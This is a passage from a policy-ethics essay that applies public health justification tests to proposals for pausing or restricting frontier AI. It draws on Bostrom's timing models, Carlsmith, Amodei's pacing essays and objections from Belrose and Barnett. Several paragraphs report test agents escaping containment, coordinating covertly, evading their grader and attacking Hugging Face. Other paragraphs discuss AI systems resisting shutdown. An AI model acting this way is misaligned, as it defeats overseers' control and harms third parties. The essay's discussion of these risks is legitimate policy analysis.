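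Consent is harder to apply to AI than to the taxi example. In medicine, informed consent includes a right to refuse. If all eight billion people had that right over a technology, any one of them could stop it, and Häggström accepts that this would have halted most of the technical progress that made societies rich. He therefore asks for democratic rather than individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and the voters understand it. A public statement of October 2025, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, has a similar condition. Its more than 50,000 signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in".

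A sceptic can answer that elected governments have let AI companies operate, and that few technologies have ever met the standard of an election fought mainly over their risks. That seems right for ordinary technologies. But few technologies come with warnings of human extinction from the people selling them, and it is not arbitrary to hold those that do to a higher standard. Häggström in effect wants companies that impose a risk to provide something similar to the public justification that Childress and colleagues require of governments that impose a restriction.

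### Restricting a business and confining a person

The hardest cases in public health, such as quarantine, compulsory vaccination and the detention of a patient with tuberculosis, involve people's bodies and movements. A pause stops a company from training certain models, but its engineers can still move freely, change jobs or improve the models they have. If the burden is lighter, a smaller benefit is enough to satisfy proportionality.

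Mill supports this step more than one might expect of a defender of liberty. He called trade "a social act", which affects other people and so falls within society's jurisdiction, and he thought restraints on producers were wrong only when they failed to produce the intended results. On that view, the main question about a pause would be whether it works.

He made an exception, though, for measures meant to make a product impossible or difficult to obtain, such as bans on alcohol and on importing opium into China. He objected to these on behalf of the buyer, whose liberty they infringe, and not the seller. Model suspension is a measure of this kind. A pause is too, in a weaker sense, because it keeps future products from people who would want them. Danger to third parties outweighs the buyer's liberty, but defenders of a restriction can't ignore that liberty by arguing that only a company's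 profits are at stake.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, compares AI with other dangerous industries. He thinks a company whose work could kill everyone if its safety arguments were wrong should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also thinks it should be illegal for the company to go ahead until a neutral third party has certified that the work meets clear safety standards. Aviation regulators already certify aircraft without building any themselves. The comparison resembles Birch's consistency test, since a state that requires certificates for airliners needs a reason not to require them for something its makers describe as more dangerous.

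The argument from commerce weakens as controls extend beyond companies. Progress in AI also comes from better algorithms, which researchers can develop without a large, visible data center. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was secretly doing this work would be "extremely scary in itself". It would also intrude on thought and inquiry, which Mill protected much more strongly than trade. So the fact that frontier AI is commercial helps to justify licensing and limits on very large training runs, but does little to justify restricting what individual researchers study.

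### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Officials can release a healthy traveller they have quarantined, but nobody could revise a policy after an AI system had killed everyone or taken permanent control. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) discusses AI systems that might evolve beyond human control and invokes the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle. Under that version, where a threat is serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because the principle covers only cost-effective measures, it leaves much of the proportionality test in place.

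According to *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, independent reviews of the responses to SARS and COVID-19 both faulted the authorities for waiting for "sufficient" evidence before acting.

A government that delays may also lose the power to act at all. *The Closing Window* (2026) analyses developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. This is a problem for Upshur's rule that milder measures must fail first, because the rule makes sense only if a pause will still be possible after they have failed.

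The obvious reply is that delay also does irreversible harm, because people who would have benefited from safe superintelligence will die before it arrives. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously, which is the main reason his argument is more useful than a simple appeal to catastrophe.

Carlsmith starts from the fact that safety research takes time. If developers build the next generation of AI before anyone has learned to make it safe, humanity may lose control of it permanently. Opponents of restraint can deny that this could happen. But if they accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, and they still refuse to slow down, then for those scenarios, he writes, "our plan is to die". The argument depends on accepting that such scenarios are realistic, and Carlsmith says openly that he isn't addressing readers who think the danger is fanciful.

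To judge how much delay is worthwhile, he turns to a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2026. The model counts only the interests of people now alive and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly extend and improve human life. Each year of delay lowers the risk from AI if the time goes into safety work, but some people die of other causes in the meantime. Whether waiting is worthwhile therefore depends on how fast the AI risk falls. Even a risk of 99 per cent would not justify waiting if waiting did nothing to reduce it. Bostrom concludes that a slowdown of a few years might be worthwhile, but not one of a decade or more.

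The answer is sensitive to the background risk. Bostrom puts an average person's yearly risk of death at 2.5 per cent, whereas Carlsmith uses 0.75 per cent, based on about 60 million deaths a year among eight billion people. He assumes that civilisation as a whole faces a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent from catastrophes other than AI, such as nuclear war. The table applies these rates to an invented case in which one year's delay cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20 per cent to 19 per cent.

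| Whose survival | Yearly background risk | Chance of reaching safe superintelligence without delay | Chance after one year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alive today, higher death rate | 2.5% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| A person alive today, lower death rate | 0.75% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Civilisation | 0.1% | 80.0% | 80.9% |

The same year of delay is harmful on balance in the first row and beneficial in the others. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight, so the last row matters most to him. He also expects the first years of safety research to bring the biggest gains, and concludes that a wiser and better coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least several years.

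This argument applies the proportionality test to each additional year of a pause, rather than once to the pause as a whole. It therefore also counts against some advocates of restraint. Carlsmith criticises those who would pause over a risk of 1 per cent or less without asking how fast the risk was falling, and those who would resume only with something like a formal proof of safety.

His conclusions about the real world are more guarded. International restraint could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, or let authoritarian states catch up, and either result might also be permanent. Enforcement would weaken over time. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He expects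 a large coalition of countries could maintain restraint for a few years, but seriously doubts it could do so for decades. He therefore wants governments to build the ability to restrain AI and use it when safety requires. He also accepts that later evidence could shift the balance against some forms of restraint, even while a significant risk remained.

Irreversibility is a better argument for a slowdown of a few years, and for preparing now so that one is possible, than for a long pause. If extinction and a permanent dictatorship are both possible and neither can be undone, irreversibility alone doesn't settle which to risk.

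### What the people building AI have asked for

In June 2026, Anthropic published a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Clark said on television that the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement followed on 28 July. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the full text. The 1,224 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, warn that AI research may soon be largely automated and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask only that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions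 needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

The frontier developers don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagree among themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, with OpenAI placing the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, thought the wording far too mild. He pointed out that somebody would close a bridge at once if experts were divided over whether its chance of disaster was 2–20 per cent or above 90 per cent.

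Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, for two reasons. AI has begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. And in July, OpenAI agents under test had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposes three steps:

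1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

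Amodei adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) says the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day.

That November, in a sequel titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Neither he nor the July signatories have asked for a pause, so citing them in support of one overstates their position.

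### Evidence of danger, or of interest?

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing a public share sale. In a newsletter published the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. A leading company could benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position, and warning that its product is dangerously powerful also helps advertise it.

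Signing rates for the July statement fit that suspicion only loosely. In a tally that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind, but Anthropic may employ more people who worry about safety. The heads of rival companies also endorsed Amodei's essay, which they would have had good reason to oppose if pacing served only the leader. However, companies that are behind might also welcome a slower leader.

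Continuing to build does not show that executives are insincere, either. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent, and if the rival does, it is 60 per cent, so you have a reason to race if the rival is racing. If neither country rushes, the chance is 10 per cent, and racing would raise it to 50. The sensible choice depends on what you expect the rival to do, so a person can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down first. Companies may be in a similar position. Häggström accepts competition as an explanation but not as an excuse, and likens the companies to players who always choose the move that benefits them at everyone else's expense.

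Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than essays. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab, his own included, had solved alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

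In the attack Perez describes, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, broke out onto the open internet and tried to evade the program grading them. Of these, 700 compromised Hugging Face's systems. Outside researchers investigated and published their findings. Regardless of anyone's motives, the incident is evidence that developers can lose control of current systems, though the damage was small and human extinction from such a loss of control remains a forecast.

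Suppose a shipowner tells port officials that every ship in the harbour, including his own, may have cholera aboard. Even if he hopes the delay will hurt his competitors more than it hurts him, the officials have reason to inspect the ships. But they would be foolish to let him run the inspection. Karpf makes a similar objection to Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Banks take those supervisors seriously because the government can impose severe penalties.

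The builders' warnings are most useful for the harm principle, because they make it harder to dismiss the danger as an outsider's fantasy. They are much less useful for necessity, because people who take the danger equally seriously disagree about whether a pause is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risk very small without a pause. If Amodei is right, a pause fails the necessity test even though the danger is real.

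## The case that the tests count against pauses and broad controls

Many people who think AI could destroy the world still oppose pausing its development. In 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about a pause among forecasters, campaigners and others who took the danger seriously. Thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause, but the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend it. Two participants, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, set out much of the case against pausing. Neither used the justification tests, but Belrose's objections bear mainly on effectiveness and Barnett's on Birch's consistency test.

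### Whether a pause would reduce the danger

Belrose thinks a pause would make a catastrophe more likely, partly because it would slow the research meant to prevent one. Engineers make complex systems safe by watching them fail and correcting them, and during a pause safety researchers would have only old models to watch. Before OpenAI launched its language model GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and mostly produced theory. Belrose thinks much of that theory was wrong and some of it still misleads the field.

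An AI pause might interrupt safety research, because researchers learn to control powerful models partly by building them. Public health measures rarely have this problem, since a lockdown doesn't close the laboratories that are working on a vaccine. The objection applies to every pause, but how much it matters depends on the models researchers already have. Belrose was writing about a halt at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model that, in Belrose's judgement, developers could already align pretty well. It would be hard to say the same of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If a pause began now, researchers would probably have enough misbehaviour to study for a year or two, but perhaps not for ten.

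Belrose also expects a pause to shift work to less careful people. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries could rent computing power abroad, and the least cautious researchers could work remotely for foreign companies. Governments outside the agreement would use the opportunity to attract investment. Companies that stayed within the law would look for gaps in the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building a model below the size limit that was more efficient for its size.

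Most of these predictions assume that some countries able to build frontier models stay out of the pause, as Belrose acknowledges. They are a serious objection to a pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to a pause that both the United States and China joined and could verify. Secret projects would still be possible under such an agreement.

Belrose's remaining objection is that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. If chips keep improving while companies are barred from training larger models, companies can then make several years' progress at once, with no time to learn from the models in between. Belrose assumed that chip performance for a given price doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate it rises 16-fold in a decade, but by only about 15 per cent in six months and 32 per cent in a year. The jump is therefore mainly a problem for long pauses,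 although companies might also stockpile chips while they wait. A government could reduce the jump by limiting chips as well, or by lifting the pause in stages. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage an orderly exit, since rival countries would be catching up and voters would be quarrelling over the issue.

Each of these repairs makes the restriction more burdensome. A pause on only the largest training runs in one country is fairly easy to impose, but also fairly easy to evade. To close the gaps, governments would have to extend it to more countries, then to chips, and eventually to research. Opponents can therefore argue that any pause strict enough to work would be more than people would tolerate.

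### What a long worldwide pause would need

Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would create the kind of grave new threat that Birch's consistency test is meant to rule out. The price of computing has roughly halved every two to three years since 1945, so if an international ban made chips ten times more expensive, technical progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Algorithms improve even faster. Barnett cites a halving time of about nine months for image recognition, which is close to Carlsmith's figure.

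Like Carlsmith, Barnett thinks stopping this progress would take intrusive surveillance. Governments would also have to suppress what most democracies regard as free speech, since better algorithms often come from published ideas, and keep every country in the agreement, even though one that left might become enormously rich. Barnett concludes, with some hesitation, that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, which might outlast the reason for creating it.

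He doesn't accuse campaigners of wanting this, but he worries that a temporary pause could become indefinite, as when Germany suspended nuclear power for three months in 2011 and ended up phasing it out. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

Alexander thinks it is "silly to worry about world dictatorships here". He argues that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them, and that people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it threatened their laptops. David Manheim, another participant, pointed to the agreements on nuclear arms and on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, none of which led to tyranny.

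Alexander also observes that California has blocked most new housing without a police state. That example supports Barnett's claim that a restriction can last for decades, but counts against his claim that only tyranny could maintain it. It isn't a close parallel, though, because a house is much harder to hide than a program on cheap hardware.

Opponents also can't count both collapse and tyranny in full against the same pause, because a pause that falls apart when nobody will enforce it has not produced a world government. Barnett recognises this, and says the need for coordination means an indefinite pause either isn't feasible or would have very bad consequences.

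The tyranny objection is therefore strong against a worldwide pause lasting decades, but weak against a two-year pause imposed while frontier training still needs large, visible data centres. Barnett was unsure in 2023 whether a brief pause would be good or bad. He was also sympathetic to licensing and compulsory liability insurance, so his argument doesn't count against every control on AI.

### The people who would die waiting

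Wilson and Dawson objected to delaying a trans fat ban because people would die during the wait. The same reasoning counts against restricting AI, because restriction would delay AI's benefits. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) now favours speeding AI up, largely because he expects it to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cited medical breakthroughs and better cybersecurity when it opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause.

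In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the paper Carlsmith draws on, Bostrom (2026) quantifies the harm of waiting, noting that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance of failure. This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, giving people 60 more years instead of 40, the limit is 33 per cent.

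The 97 per cent figure is a break-even point for average life expectancy, and it shouldn't be read as a risk people ought to accept. Bostrom himself notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. His later models allow for this caution, and for the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In the basic timing model, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r* as research proceeds. If the launch happens after *t* years, the expected number of remaining years of life is:

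*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the years of life that follow. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). After that, another year of research takes away more expected life than it adds. The table shows this stopping point, calculated from the formula, next to some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends.

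| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Risk at which to stop waiting | Delay if risk starts at 5% | at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best choice is to launch while there is still a 19 per cent chance that everyone will die. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the waits, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safe one.

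A more elaborate version recommends moving quickly until a system capable of superintelligence exists and then pausing before full release, because researchers can learn most from the real system. In a scenario where such a system is five years away, the best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20 per cent and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. But the model assumes that safety research goes very fast for the first 3.6 months and fairly fast for the next year, so these recommendations largely repeat the assumptions. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, also doubts that governments could achieve a late pause more easily than an early one.

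The death rate in Bostrom's model is a bigger weakness. It is more than three times Carlsmith's, because a constant death rate has to be that high to give an average of 40 remaining years. Most people die old, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. Using Carlsmith's rate in the same formula raises the recommended delay from 8 months to about 11 years for a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Eleven years is probably somewhat too long, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the model clearly exaggerates the case for hurrying.

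The answer also depends on how much weight future people get. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because civilisation might last for billions of years and one per cent of a billion is 10 million. That argument gives full weight to everyone who might ever live, so the deaths of people now alive hardly affect the result. The 2026 model gives future people no weight at all. Most people's views lie somewhere between the two. Bostrom doesn't claim that the 2026 model's view is right, and in an online reply to critics he said it might form one part of a more plausible view.

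Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, although the surgery in Bostrom's comparison would require it. He also suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the burden of proof should fall on anyone who would take that risk on other people's behalf.

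Exempting medical AI from a pause would save only some of the lives at stake if Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are right. In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, they argue that the main obstacle to better medicine is a world economy too small to support it. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes a similar point by comparing a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too. Both arguments rely on large effects that nobody has yet observed, so people who demand firm evidence of AI's dangers should demand equally firm evidence that it will produce the predicted cures.

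Still, the harm from delay counts against every pause, in proportion to its length. Proportionality also covers benefits that a policy prevents, so these deaths count even if, as supporters might say, disease would cause them and the government would not. That distinction could matter for blame. The harm is smallest for a short pause that leaves existing models in use, and largest for a permanent stop. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. He thought a century without advanced AI had a more than even chance of ending in extinction or steep decline, most likely through engineered diseases, but he also thought that short, well-designed pauses could help a lot.

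Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he considers some pauses less dangerous than others. If a leading developer pauses to spend its head start on safety work, the pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium with a national security exemption could move AI work into the military. A strict worldwide ban might avoid that, but it would be the hardest to end.

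### What COVID-19 says about the tests

Schüklenk, in *Public Health, Public Health Ethics Principlism, and Good Governance* (2024), raises a problem with the tests themselves. Schüklenk, a philosopher at Queen's University in Canada, accepts that slowing the spread of COVID-19 was a reasonable aim. But he thinks public health ethics gave cover to policies that made little sense even when governments introduced them:

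- Ontario closed its provincial parks and nature reserves, which made it illegal to cycle alone on a deserted trail.
- Passengers flying from Zurich to Frankfurt at one point had to wear masks on the plane but not in either busy airport.
- Canada made arriving air travellers wait for test results in expensive approved hotels, where crowded check-ins gave them another chance to catch the virus.
- Many countries effectively closed their schools for one to two years, in some places even after vaccines were widely available.

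He blames principlism, an approach that gives officials a list of moral principles but no theory for ranking them. British Columbia's framework had eight, including the harm principle, least restrictive means, reciprocity and proportionality. When principles conflict, officials can choose the ones that support what they already want to do, and another committee using the same list could reach the opposite decision. Citizens can't predict what will happen next or what would end a restriction. Politicians said they were "following the science", although science can't settle how much schooling a child should lose to protect an older person.

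Schüklenk's evidence on school closures is mostly about the harm they did. Megan Kuhfeld and colleagues compared American test scores across three school years affected by the pandemic. In 2020–21, schools in poor areas fell further behind in maths, while those in richer areas did not. Schools in poor areas also lost more ground in reading. Germany's education minister reported that 65 per cent of students had not made up what they missed, and that depression among schoolchildren had risen by 75 per cent.

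In 2020, Dimitri Christakis and colleagues tried to estimate the years of life lost to missed primary schooling in the United States, using earlier research that links education to lifespan. Their estimate was 13.8 million years based on American studies (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 42.1 million) and 0.8 million based on European studies (0.1 to 2.4 million). They thought that keeping primary schools open would probably have led to fewer lost years of life, even with a larger first wave.

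The test scores are better evidence than the lifespan estimates, which are projections and differ by a factor of 17 depending on whose studies one uses. But the scores don't separate the effect of closed schools from everything else the pandemic did to poor families, and Schüklenk admits that causation is very hard to establish here. The scores also don't measure how many infections the closures prevented. On this evidence, closures of a year or more look hard to defend, especially once vaccines were available. The evidence against the short closures that Birch considered is much weaker.

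Schüklenk's examples are also hard to use against the tests, because he relies on two of the tests himself. He says governments had to show that a policy's aim outweighed its burdens and that they had chosen the means that infringed liberty least, and he cites the Siracusa Principles in support. Ontario's trail closures fail these tests, since the virus spread mainly in crowded indoor places. Two of the three guidance documents he examines most closely were about who should get vaccines first, so they can't have justified closing a school or a trail.

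But governments that had such lists still adopted these policies, so that part of his criticism still holds. It applies most clearly to frameworks that let officials trade one principle against another, such as the one in which Allen and Selgelid suggest that strength on one condition can offset weakness on another. It applies less to the five conditions of Childress and colleagues, because a measure must meet all of them, but proportionality still leaves officials a lot of room for judgement. A minister who wanted an AI pause could announce that the experts had found it necessary without saying how much risk the public should accept.

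Officials who misuse the tests can also make later restrictions harder to impose. In a survey Schüklenk cites, 61 per cent of Canadians said the handling of the pandemic had permanently eroded their trust in the federal government, though some of them may have wanted stricter rules. Bostrom similarly fears that if an AI pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they will be less willing to accept one later, when it might be needed.

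## The case that the public health comparison fails

Supporters and opponents of a pause both assume that the justification tests apply to AI. One objection to both is that public health writers designed the tests for infectious disease, and AI is too different. Hardly anyone has argued this at length, so anyone making the case has to assemble it from work on virus research, farm antibiotics and the shutdown of AI systems. Six differences matter most. The comparison fails only if a difference makes a test useless for distinguishing good measures from bad ones, rather than just stricter or looser.

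### Who bears the restriction, and who made the danger

Quarantine confines people, while AI rules mostly restrict companies, products and chips. A test designed to protect people's freedom to leave home may be too strict for a cap on computing power. This difference mainly affects the least infringement condition and the burden of proof under necessity, making both less strict.

Public health already restricts businesses, so the comparison doesn't fail just because AI safety measures burden companies. Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, discuss a European Union ban on giving antibiotics to whole groups of healthy livestock. The ban binds farmers and confines nobody, yet they judge it by two of the ideas they apply to HIV testing, the harm principle and the public interest. They note that measures involving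 the body, such as injections, carry a greater risk of physical coercion. This is a reason to give burdens on companies less weight than burdens on people's bodies, but the same test applies to both.

In *Gain-of-Function Research*, Selgelid (2016) uses the term for research that makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn how to prepare for such a strain. He suggests that exposing people to a risk they haven't agreed to could itself count as restricting their liberty. If so, the laboratory, rather than those restricting it, has to pass the public health tests, for instance by showing that no safer experiment would be equally useful.

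Selgelid wasn't writing about AI, but the same reasoning would require a developer to justify a risky training run to everyone it endangers. If governments found that the developer had failed to do so, they would still have to ask whether a ban would work before they could justify one.

Selgelid also discusses a stricter view from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. On this view, others may override the right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers and pedestrians can accept each other's risks on those terms. It is less clear that the same terms justify the risks AI developers impose on a farmer who never uses AI and may gain little from it. Selgelid thinks Hansson's condition is too absolute and would treat fairness as a matter of degree.

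A wild virus also has no owner. Harlan's ship passenger didn't create yellow fever and made no money from it, which is partly why it seems right to support people in quarantine. An AI developer creates the risk, profits from it and knows more about it than anyone else. Under reciprocity, this weakens the developer's claim to compensation, but not the claims of customers who built their work around a model they had no part in making.

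The harm principle becomes easier to apply. Selgelid cites Suzanne Uniacke's argument that scientists bear moral responsibility for harms they foresee and enable, even when someone else causes them. A developer whose model helps a stranger make a weapon is in much the same position.

The developer's knowledge is a problem for the regulator, however, because an AI inspector may depend on the company for access and records, while a port doctor can examine a passenger without the shipowner's help. Regulators of virus research have a similar difficulty. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo, 2025) describes how a U.S. executive order of May 2025 gave research institutions' own biosafety committees a central role in identifying and reporting dangerous work. Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo, who had served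 on earlier federal review boards that included a bioethicist, recommend several layers of review. An AI regulator could likewise demand access and outside reviewers, so its dependence on the company is a reason to give it inspection powers rather than to drop the tests.

### Dangers that don't end, and work that can move

Epidemics usually subside, so a quarantine can be expected to end. Restrictions on AI have no similar expected end, because developers may keep producing more capable systems for as long as they can afford to. This makes proportionality harder to satisfy. People who would accept a burden for forty days may find it intolerable for forty years, and officials would have to keep checking whether a milder measure had become available.

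But the contrast is only with quarantine, which is one part of public health. In Malawi, according to Johnson and colleagues, 7.1 per cent of the general population has HIV, decades after the epidemic began. Antibiotic resistance has no natural end either, since bacteria will keep evolving for as long as people use the drugs. Governments respond to such dangers with standing rules, and an AI licensing system would also be a set of standing rules. An indefinite pause is much more like a permanent quarantine, and it would need a condition for ending it.

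Work on AI can also continue abroad. A country that isolates infected travellers will usually have fewer infections than if it had done nothing, even if its neighbour doesn't isolate them. But if a country stops training frontier models, a rival may build them anyway, and the country that stopped may face the same danger with less influence over it. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, make this point about viruses, arguing that limits on American laboratories can't bind other nations and may give adversaries an opening.

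This complicates the effectiveness test and, as Belrose's objections showed, counts heavily against a pause by one country. But the test can still separate measures that depend on foreign cooperation from those that don't. Suspending a model that has been attacking domestic computers protects those computers, regardless of what anyone is training abroad.

Because the risks of altered viruses cross borders, Selgelid thinks the ethical acceptability of the research depends partly on whether other countries accept it. This reasoning also applies to a rival state that carried on with dangerous AI work after other countries had stopped, since it would expose those countries' citizens to the risk too.

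### A danger that can work against the measure

Unlike a cholera bacterium on a quarantined ship, a capable AI system might detect an attempt to shut it down, and Perez argues that it could resist or find a way around the attempt. Perez also describes two more ordinary obstacles: several parties may each control part of a system, and stopping it in one place may leave it running in another.

A disease can't plan a way around a public health measure. People break quarantine or hide a fever, and bacteria evolve drug resistance, but those people are not the disease, and evolution doesn't involve planning. Officials can therefore expect a measure that stopped the last outbreak to work roughly as well in the next one of the same kind. If an AI system can look for gaps in a measure, a successful drill is weaker evidence that the measure will work in a real incident.

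Whether a measure passes the effectiveness test depends partly on when the government imposes it. A suspension ordered late is less likely to pass, because the system may already be running on machines that the developer doesn't control. Acting before anyone has trained such a system is more likely to work, because the government then has only people and chips to restrain.

It is uncertain how much this matters today. Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system, though this doesn't show that the systems resisted. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Lawmakers and engineers can supply much of what was missing.

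The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are more worrying, because they were trying to evade the program that graded them. Even so, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. For now, because AI systems might resist a measure, it must meet a higher standard to count as effective. If nobody could inspect or stop a future system, every later restriction would fail the test, so officials who expected such a system would have a strong reason to act before it existed.

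### When the worst case is extinction

When the harm to avoid is human extinction, almost any restriction can seem proportionate. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A measure that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 million lives on average. Both a licensing requirement and a ban on every computer in the world could pass a proportionality test on that basis, so the test would not help a government choose between them.

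This is the most damaging of the six differences. Selgelid illustrates a smaller version of the problem with made-up numbers for research on H5N1 bird flu. If scientists don't do the research, there is a 10 per cent chance that a natural pandemic kills 100 million people, which gives 10 million expected deaths. If they do, they may find better ways to control the disease, but an accident or a malicious user may start a pandemic.

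| Choice (Selgelid's invented figures) | Expected deaths | Worst possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain from the research | 10 million | 100 million deaths |
| Go ahead | 9.66 million | 2.5 billion deaths (0.06% chance) |

A rule that minimises expected deaths favours the research. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favours refraining.

Selgelid thinks neither rule is right in every case. To show what is wrong with relying on averages, he imagines a die that pays $20,001 on five of its faces and costs the player $100,000 on the sixth. The bet is worth 83 cents on average, but most people would be foolish to risk their house on it. Maximin can be too cautious because it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is and how much people must give up to avoid it.

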